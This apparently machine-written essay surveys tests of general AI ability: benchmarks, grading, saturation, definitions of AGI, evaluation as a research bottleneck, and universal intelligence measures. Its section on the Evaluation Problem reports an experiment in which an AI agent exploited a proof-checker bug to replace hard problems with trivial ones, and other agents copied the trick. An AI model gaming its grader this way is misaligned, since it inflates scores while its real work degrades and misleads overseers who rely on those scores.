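# Tests of general AI ability as a bottleneck and a milestone on the way to AGI

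## What tests of general AI ability are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across roughly the full range of intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide that range must be, how well a system must perform, and whether it must also learn new things the way people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Several large AI companies now say AGI is their goal, so how to tell whether a system is getting close has become a practical question.

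Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A test suite combines several benchmarks or task types to cover a broad ability. Tests of general ability aim to measure generality, which is how evenly a system's competence extends across different kinds of task, rather than how well it does on any one. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at long division than any person but has no generality. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text in reply.

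### From one question to a published score

In one test item, a model sees an image of a neon sign with letters of several colors and has to list the color of the third letter of each word, in order. The right answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on this item and 543 others. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for tasks that people find easy and that seem absurd for a strong model to get wrong. They kept a task only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it at least once, so a model's error rate on the benchmark will be higher than its error rate on everyday questions.

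The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls the model's input, memory and tools. Kelly and colleagues kept theirs as simple as possible, with one question, one reply, no standing instructions, no web search and no way to run code. Other tests need much more, because a model that has to repair a large program must be able to open files and run them. The research group Epoch AI found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a materials science benchmark when it had no tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and people use the system as a whole. They concede that the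 same model would then count as more intelligent when it has better software around it.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Kelly and colleagues therefore asked every question six times, which gave 3,264 answers per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each reply Yes or No, using the question, the reference answer and written rules (the word "ten" counts as 10, and 180 minutes count as 3 hours). Refusals and empty replies counted as wrong, which lowered some models' scores. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's replies, for example, and this reduced its score on the strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Another model checked the grading and judged about 3% of the answers marked wrong to be arguably right.

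Scores also depend on how results are averaged. Most benchmarks report the share of single tries that succeed, and on that measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. Kelly and colleagues also grouped their items into families of four closely related tasks and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. If a model answers an item correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four replies drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. Five right out of six gives 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the four items' values, so a model that gets one of 24 replies wrong scores 33% for that family, even though 96% of its replies were correct. Under this rule GPT-6.2 Astra's average drops to 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5's to 63.0%, which widens the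 gap between them from 6.6 points to 29.4 with the same answers and grading.

A score also needs a point of comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. Kelly and colleagues gave the original question in each family to four people, who could use pen and paper but not a calculator or search engine. People answered correctly 80.3% of the time across all 315 candidate questions. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved and removed others that failed a quality check. On the remaining 136 questions, people had answered correctly 90.8% of the time.

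The comparison between 97.8% and 90.8% is too weak to show that the best model beats people at easy questions. Nobody tested people on the variants, including the neon sign question, though all four people solved the question it was based on. Dropping the questions that people found hard raised the human score, while keeping only questions that some model had got wrong lowered the models' scores. No one knows how far these effects cancel out.

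The neon sign is among 112 items that the researchers published. They keep the other 432 as a held-out set, hidden from developers so that nobody can train a system on it. Models are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so once an item and its answer are online, a later model may be trained on them. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a correct answer hard to interpret because the model may have memorized it. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private items, and they want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results.

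Even a well-guarded test can become saturated, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as the point where the top models' scores are so close that the test can no longer reliably separate them. The standard example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On Vals AI's archived *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the top three models stood at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% on September 1, 2026, with a gap between first and third of about one and a half questions. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says it became saturated about two years after its release, which he considers a long time given that most benchmarks now last months. Saturation also depends on how a test is scored. Humanity's First Exam is close to saturated when models get a single try, but far from it when a model has to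 be right every time.

### Three definitions of AGI

Being able to read neon signs does not make a system generally intelligent. Which tests are relevant to AGI depends on how the term is defined, and the definitions in use lead to quite different tests.

One family of definitions compares the system with a human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues similarly ask whether a system has all the cognitive capabilities people have, and would compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Tests for these definitions use a wide range of tasks, each measuring one mental ability such as memory or reasoning, and a serious weakness in any ability counts against the system. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave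 GPT-5, now several generations old, 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems in that study fail the standard because their abilities are uneven, however well they do on knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialized professional know-how. They call their target human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI.

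OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, date that wording to 2018; Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's AGI mission this April without repeating the definition. The natural test for this definition is paid work. GDPval, as Epoch AI describes it, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and for each task a specialist ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, in fields from architecture to animation. Its main measure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

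The two tests give very different results. In one round of GDPval, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result was 16.1%, from Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, although The Decoder reports that this was up from 2.5% eight months earlier. The difference must come partly from the size and type of job, such as a document or spreadsheet for GDPval and a finished animation for the Remote Labor Index. Neither test settles whether a system outperforms people at *most* valuable work. GDPval covers only occupations that are mainly digital, and the Charter's wording has no such limit.

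ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, rejects the economic definition. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old. On this view, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so its skill reveals little about how it would handle a task nobody prepared it for. The test should therefore consist of unfamiliar problems that need no schooling or specialist knowledge. OpenAI has since reported a score of 99.9% on the third version of ARC Prize's test in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

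An imaginary system shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose it has trained on every existing office job and does them all better than the staff, but cannot learn a new job that appears next year. It may well meet the OpenAI Charter's definition. It fails ARC Prize's, and under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme it loses points because it cannot store what it learns. Someone worried about employment will not much care that its skill came from training on those particular jobs, but someone who wants AI to make discoveries in new fields should care a good deal. Fletcher and Khan suggest, more suspiciously, that a company's definition directs attention to what the company sells and lets it put off the rest. That seems a fair warning, though it does not show that any of the definitions is wrong.

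### Turing's game, chess and the Winograd schemas

Long before the current benchmarks, people used other tests as proxies for general intelligence. Those tests are now only of historical interest, and machines have passed the three best-known ones.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. Passing seemed to require very broad ability, since the judge may raise any subject. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game in five-minute sessions with GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular character, and judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Few researchers treated this as the arrival of AGI. By then people had been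 talking to language models every day for more than two years, and knew how fluent they were and where they failed.

Chess had a narrower appeal. Strong players plan, judge and calculate, and in 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special-purpose chips that examined some 200 million positions a second. It could do nothing but play chess. Engineers learned about search and fast hardware from the victory, but programs that could hold a conversation or run an errand were still decades away.

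In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas because he was dissatisfied with the Turing test, which a chatbot could get through by dodging questions. The schemas are pairs of sentences built on an example by Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar does not help, so the solver apparently has to know something about objects and containers. Levesque expected that statistics over large bodies of text would not be enough. By 2019 language models trained on text and then tuned on similar puzzles scored above 90%, but they still made common-sense errors elsewhere. Some of these errors persist. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected in 2026, the model had missed a changed detail and either solved the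 famous version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Engineers found ways for machines to play chess and solve Winograd schemas without the broad abilities that people need for those tasks. Both tests had relied on the inference that if people need a certain ability to do a task, a machine that does the task must have that ability too.

### Bottleneck and milestone

One claim about today's tests is that evaluation holds AI progress back. Burnell and colleagues write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, and they find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). ARC Prize argues that deliberate progress needs the right "feedback signal", so a field that measures the wrong thing will build the wrong systems. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to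 assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, makes the more modest claim that benchmarks are not getting harder fast enough, which limits measurement of the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes technical progress as outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluating it. Burnham disagrees with the more pessimistic versions of the claim and calls the present almost a golden age of benchmarking, because more capable models give tests more to measure. Another problem with the claim is that benchmarks saturate because models improve, so a shortage of unsaturated tests is poor evidence that progress has stalled.

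The other claim is that test results can mark how far progress has come. A milestone is a result named in advance as marking a stage of progress. Burnell and colleagues call AGI a critical milestone and want measurements that show the distance to it. Fletcher and Khan would rather treat AGI as a contested area of research than as a line that the winning company can declare it has crossed. One claim can be true without the other. Chess gave researchers a clear target for forty years, but Deep Blue reached it without having general intelligence.

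## How evaluation can limit AI research

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (April 2025) that evaluation was about to matter more than training. For decades, in Yao's account, new methods were the difficult and exciting part of AI research. Benchmarks took less thought because researchers could base them on things people already did, such as translation or chess. Citation counts fit this view. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations when Yao wrote, while the report on its main benchmark, a set of translation tasks, had about 1,300. Yao expected the focus on methods to change because a single way of training models had begun to work on almost any task that someone could score.

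### Training against a grader

Yao's recipe starts with a large model trained on text, which gives it general knowledge. The model then learns to reason in words before it acts, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, improves its results on chosen tasks. OpenAI had earlier tried reinforcement learning without first training on text. Its systems learned to play the video game Dota, but they never came close to general computer use, and skills from one setting did not carry over to another. Training on text was not enough by itself either, and Yao thinks the missing part was written reasoning. An agent he built on GPT-2, an early language model, needed millions of steps to improve at a single text-based game, and the skill did not transfer to new games.

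Reinforcement learning uses a grader's scores to train a model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and an automatic check passes two of them, for an average score of 0.25. In one common version, the training software then changes the model slightly to make the two successful attempts (0.75 above the average) more likely and the six failures (0.25 below it) less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model is better at whatever the check rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

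If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When a share *p* of attempts succeeds, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. Problems that a model always solves are therefore useless for this kind of training, just as they are useless for comparing models. Developers need a steady supply of harder problems that a machine can still grade.

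Once the same recipe for building AI models works across many subjects, a clever method for one kind of task might gain 5%, in Yao's illustration, while the next general model gains 30% without targeting that task. Harder exams help only briefly because models built with the same recipe soon solve them too. The remaining work is to decide which tasks are worth scoring and how to score them.

Yao's best example of how evaluation can limit research is memory. Benchmarks normally run each task separately and average the results. A software engineer who fixes a hundred faults in one large program gets quicker as the program becomes familiar, but a model in a standard test starts afresh each time. A method that let the model learn from the first fifty faults would not raise its score. According to Yao, such memory methods exist, but academic researchers lack the benchmarks to show the need for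 them. Here the lack of a suitable test does hold research back, because a useful method appears to make no difference.

The essay presents few measurements, and Yao goes too far in saying the recipe is guaranteed to work under the usual test conditions. But the prediction that AI would solve harder exams sooner and sooner has held up well.

### A research cycle with one slow step

According to the RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers use benchmark scores to make every training decision, including which data to mix and which version to release. If those scores take a long time to collect, faster programming does less to speed up research.

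An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. A team spends four weeks building a new version of a model and two weeks evaluating it, and cannot start on the next version until it has the results. AI tools then make the building ten times faster. Building now takes 0.4 weeks, evaluation still takes two, and the cycle shrinks from 6 weeks to 2.4, which makes the team 2.5 times as fast. If building takes *B* weeks and evaluation takes *E*, and building becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

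(*B* + *E*) / (*B*/*s* + *E*).

As *s* grows, *B*/*s* shrinks toward zero and the factor approaches (*B* + *E*)/*E*, which here is 6/2, or three. Speeding up building alone therefore can't make this team more than three times as fast. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

The threefold limit applies only if evaluation still takes two weeks. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, guesses that AI roughly doubles the speed of that work, though he is very uncertain. If the team's evaluation also became twice as fast, the cycle would take 1.4 weeks, making the team more than four times as fast as at the start. The team could also start building the next version before the results arrive, but it might then build on a mistake.

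Evaluation can also get slower as models improve. The RLHF Book's lecture describes testing the strongest models as running hours-long expert tasks many times. If better models lengthened the team's evaluation from two weeks to four, the cycle would take 4.4 weeks even with building ten times faster, and the team would be only about 1.4 times as fast overall. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether evaluation can keep pace with the rest of the work.

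### How quickly tests wear out

GPQA Diamond came out at the end of 2023 and was useful as a test for two years. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI stresses how much effort went into it. Many experts reviewed each question, and they tried one another's questions to confirm, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists.

FrontierMath followed a similar course. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark in November 2024 as hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians, and the leading models of the time solved under 2%. Epoch AI added a harder part, Tier 4, in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, up from 83.0% for the previous model, when it came out in early September 2026, 22 months after the benchmark's launch.

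Models had partly solved the MirrorCode benchmark before anyone outside the project could use it. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model receives the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way. Adamczewski intended the tasks to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early ones during development. One program they reproduced was a text converter with about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do this, but has no data on it. At the time of the interview, models could not yet reproduce programs of around 100,000 lines, although they made substantial progress on them.

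New tests also take more work and money to build, because the tasks have to be harder. Among these examples, ASI-Bench, a set of 60 scientific research projects, took the most recorded work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *ASI-BENCH* that they spent more than 31,000 working hours on it, or over 500 per project, about a quarter of a working year. They started with more than 1,300 ideas and kept fewer than one in twenty. Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval, its test of office work.

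A few million dollars is a small expense for a large AI company, and Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets against the companies' revenue. Development time is harder to reduce. A team can hire more people to write tasks in parallel, and Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have sped MirrorCode up a lot. But some steps have to happen in order, and if the basic software takes six months to build, the models may have advanced by the time there is a first result.

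### When nobody knows the answer

GPQA, FrontierMath and MirrorCode all have answer keys. Someone knew the solution to each problem before any model saw it, and programmers had already written every program in MirrorCode. Answer keys become difficult to make once a model is better than the best experts. The experts cannot answer the problems that would show how much better it is, and they may not be able to follow its work well enough to grade it by hand.

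*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how AI might develop from human-level AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes informally as a system more capable than large organizations of people. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This requires frequent numerical feedback that covers general ability, remains valid above human level and grows as fast as the systems do. Genewein and colleagues call providing this feedback the Evaluation Problem. They say that nobody yet knows how to do it, and that without such feedback self-improvement might stall or degenerate.

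Degeneration is the less obvious danger. The report describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to other agents and other problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. If a system had been trained on the checker's verdicts, its scores would have gone up while its mathematics got worse. Checking the verdicts by hand works only as long as people can keep up.

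Genewein and colleagues see two ways forward. Machines could create the tests, for instance by having one system set problems for another or by letting systems compete, but it is unclear how a finite set of such contests would measure general intelligence. Alternatively, researchers could score progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, where feedback is rare and noisy.

Mathematics partly avoids this problem, because some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of unsolved problems of this kind, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Mathematicians had not found one, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly because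 it has only 222,778 pairs of rows to test. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution, crediting three people and the company's model Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

Few problems fit this format. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem must interest mathematicians, have resisted serious attempts and have a solution that a computer can verify. Burnham says the main difficulty is thinking of such a problem. Even after review, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions, and a third because the smallest counterexample might be too large to check.

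It has also become hard to tell whether to credit a solution to people or to AI. After a team used AI to help solve a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a mathematical object, one member said it would probably be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. Epoch AI at first credited such solutions to people, then added a label for joint work in September.

A second approach uses Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August. For each problem, a model has up to 72 hours and $300 of computing to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts,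 GPT-6 Astra solved five in total, at a cost of over $220,000.

The Lean requirement makes the problems harder. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A low score may therefore reflect difficulty translating proofs into Lean as well as a lack of mathematical ability.

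Even a test made of unsolved problems does not last long, because it shrinks each time someone solves one, and the supply of famous open problems is limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may train on these solutions, so fair comparisons will have to leave them out.

People have to grade the answers that a computer can't check. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought 30 experts together for two days in October to grade five systems on ten problems. That is about 60 days of expert time for at most 50 answers. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems in the same week, and that 42% of them came with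 a complete proof in Lean, which a computer can check. The other 200 or so need expert readers until someone translates them into Lean.

Despite its name, ASI-Bench uses problems that have already been solved. Each project has a reference solution, and the benchmark varies how much help the system gets. At the first level the system receives the full procedure, at the second only the type of method, and at the third just the goal and the data. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the average score fell from 50.9 to 29.1 without the procedure, then only to 26.6 without the method as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems have more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing the method. The best system tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, scored 51.6 at the third level, and stronger models have come out since. The benchmark measures how well a system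 works without guidance, but it cannot show whether the system has gone beyond what Zhou and colleagues know.

### Automated research as a test case

If evaluation is the slow step, AI should speed up research most where a grader already exists, and least where someone has to judge an idea before trying it. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in other models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed training methods and data, and the results were scored on public safety benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the unwanted behavior.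 They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten kinds of behavior.

Models have done less well at judging ideas in advance. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton built a test called *TASTE* (August 2026), in which a model sees two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

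With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points. The original 60% is therefore only weak evidence that the best model beats guessing, and the rerun does not show that newer models are worse. The gap to 77% is too large to be due to luck. However, the answer key is a set of expert opinions, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points for disagreeing with them, which is a small-scale example of the Evaluation Problem.

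*IdeaTaste* (2026) reached a similar result by another method. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers the same research communities published in 2026. The agents found the general directions more easily than the concrete approaches. Matching later papers is an odd standard, because an idea better than anyone else's would count as a miss. But experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the agents' unmatched ideas do not seem to have been better than the published ones.

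Models have done better when they could run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI therefore has research judgment in some settings. These results fit the view that models do well when each step produces a measurable outcome, and poorly when they have to predict which project will succeed. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and four experiments are too few to settle the question.

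Choosing test items is a judgment of the second kind. Burnham was unimpressed by the unsolved problems that AI systems suggested for Epoch AI's benchmark. Adamczewski also found that AI suggestions for MirrorCode lacked taste, but saw an improvement between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Both models are now several generations old, and this part of the argument could soon be out of date.

### Progress and knowledge of progress

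Evaluation may not be the first limit researchers run into. Genewein and colleagues list it alongside six others, including shortages of data, money and energy, the chance that current methods will not reach AGI, and the tendency of research to get harder as a field matures. They call evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement but do not know which of the seven would stop progress and which would only slow it.

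Suppose the invented research team spends three of its four building weeks waiting for training runs on a limited number of chips. Doing the remaining week's work ten times faster shortens the cycle from 6 weeks to 5.1, and the team now spends more time waiting for chips than testing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more hardware and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They give no comparable figure for the supply of good tests, so it is hard to say which limit comes first. The two limits also overlap, since long tests use a lot of computing power.

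Burnham doesn't consider a saturated test a failure. If models solve a benchmark completely on the day it comes out, people still learn that models can do those tasks, which may have been in doubt a few months earlier. To avoid wasted effort, Burnham would try a few sample tasks before building the full benchmark and abandon the project if models solve them. Any task that someone wants done, and that half a day of effort cannot get a model to do, is material for a new benchmark. Even when individual tests are saturated, combining many results can still separate the leading models, as Lee does in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

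These points address the concern about measurement better than the concern about research. A saturated test shows that models can do its tasks, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two new training methods if both produce models that score 98%.

The events of 2026 are a more serious problem for the bottleneck argument. In mid-2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at a mathematics contest for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 had been saturated since September, so developers evidently did not need an unsaturated public benchmark to keep making progress.

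Rapid progress in mathematics is what we would expect from Yao's account, because mathematics is where work is easiest to grade. But progress has also continued where people have to judge the work. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human graders, rose more than sixfold in eight months. Either skills learned on gradable tasks carry over to other work, or companies have found ways to score that work privately. Burnham assumes that the large developers have well-funded internal test suites, which outsiders do not see.

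Much of the disagreement goes away if one distinguishes between evaluation limiting progress and evaluation limiting what people know about progress. When GPQA saturates, companies can continue with their own tests, but outsiders lose a way to compare models, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a new system. Evaluation limits progress itself when developers have no reward to train on or cannot tell whether a change has helped. Yao's missing memory benchmark is one example, and the choice between safety proposals may be another. Evidence that evaluation limits knowledge is plentiful, but evidence that it limits progress is much thinner and concerns particular kinds of work.

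Genewein and colleagues note that some proposed and existing rules allow further development only if a model passes evaluations. Under such a rule, a company that cannot show what its model can do may have to stop development, even if it knows how to build the next model.

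## Choosing tasks that represent general ability

A test of general ability may be used to guide research or to decide if a company may release a model, and the choice of tasks can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system translates perfectly but cannot do arithmetic, and another does perfect arithmetic but cannot translate. On a test with three translation tasks and one arithmetic task, the first system scores 75% and the second 25%. With three arithmetic tasks and one translation task, the scores swap. Both tests cover the same two abilities, and the tasks alone don't show which test is better.

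A longer list has the same problem, because any omitted task has a weight of zero and a task included in ten versions counts ten times. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that human intelligence tests also vary in their mix of tasks. One may contain many logic puzzles, another more language and a third more visual reasoning, depending on the designers' culture, values and theory of intelligence. Fletcher and Khan similarly criticize Levels of AGI, a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme that grades systems by performance and generality. The scheme leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them.

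Giving every possible task the same weight does not work either. There are infinitely many tasks, so equal weights would all be zero. Even with a finite number, the no-free-lunch theorem for search methods shows that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, because relying on a pattern that helps with one problem hurts on another. So a system can only be generally capable relative to some view of which tasks matter more.

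A finite list could still be good enough if performance changes gradually from one kind of task to the next. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) shows mathematically that if a system's score can change by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance between two sets of tests, its result on one set limits what it can score on nearby sets. A few well-spread sets can then stand in for a whole region of tasks. But language models' performance does not always change gradually. Kelly and colleagues found that models sometimes missed a changed detail in a famous puzzle and solved the original instead. Someone also has to decide which region to cover.

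There are two principled ways to choose the tasks. One is to include every environment a computer could simulate and give the simpler ones more weight. The other is to sample the mental abilities that psychologists have found in people.

### Weighting every computable environment

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that an agent is more intelligent the better it can reach its goals across many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses in each round how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a capable agent will notice after some rounds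 and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

They define an agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is a single environment. *E* is the set of all environments, including ones that involve chance, that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

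In a toy case with only three environments, whose complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, so its score is 0.5. Agent B earns the full reward only in the other two, so its score is 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375. Agent A ranks higher, although agent B succeeds in twice as many environments.

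The real measure covers infinitely many environments, so success in one adds little to the score unless that environment is very simple. Legg and Hutter use the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. A very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

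Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that follows Occam's razor will sometimes lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a game that pays $10 for every "yes" until the thirteenth round, when a "yes" gets the player shot. A player who failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck. But games like this count for less than games with one steady rule, so an agent that follows Occam's razor still does better on average.

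Not everyone accepts this reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of up to about 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Whenever infinitely many environments have positive weights with a finite total, some finite group holds nearly all of the weight, so the objection is about whether simple environments are the right group.

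### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on its language, so to measure complexity, Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program in its own language. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog, a language built around logic, would favor environments with logical rules.

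Suppose that another reference machine reverses the complexities in the toy case, so that the environment that took 1 bit to describe now takes 3, and the one that took 3 now takes 1. Agent A's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and Agent B's rises from 0.375 to 0.75, so B now ranks above A even though neither agent has changed.

Switching machines can change an environment's complexity only by a limited amount, because one machine can run another's programs with an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. The switch adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity. That is a small correction for very long programs, but each bit can double or halve a weight. An interpreter of only 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, could therefore change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter knew about the problem in 2007. They expected the choice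 between simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents, and admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

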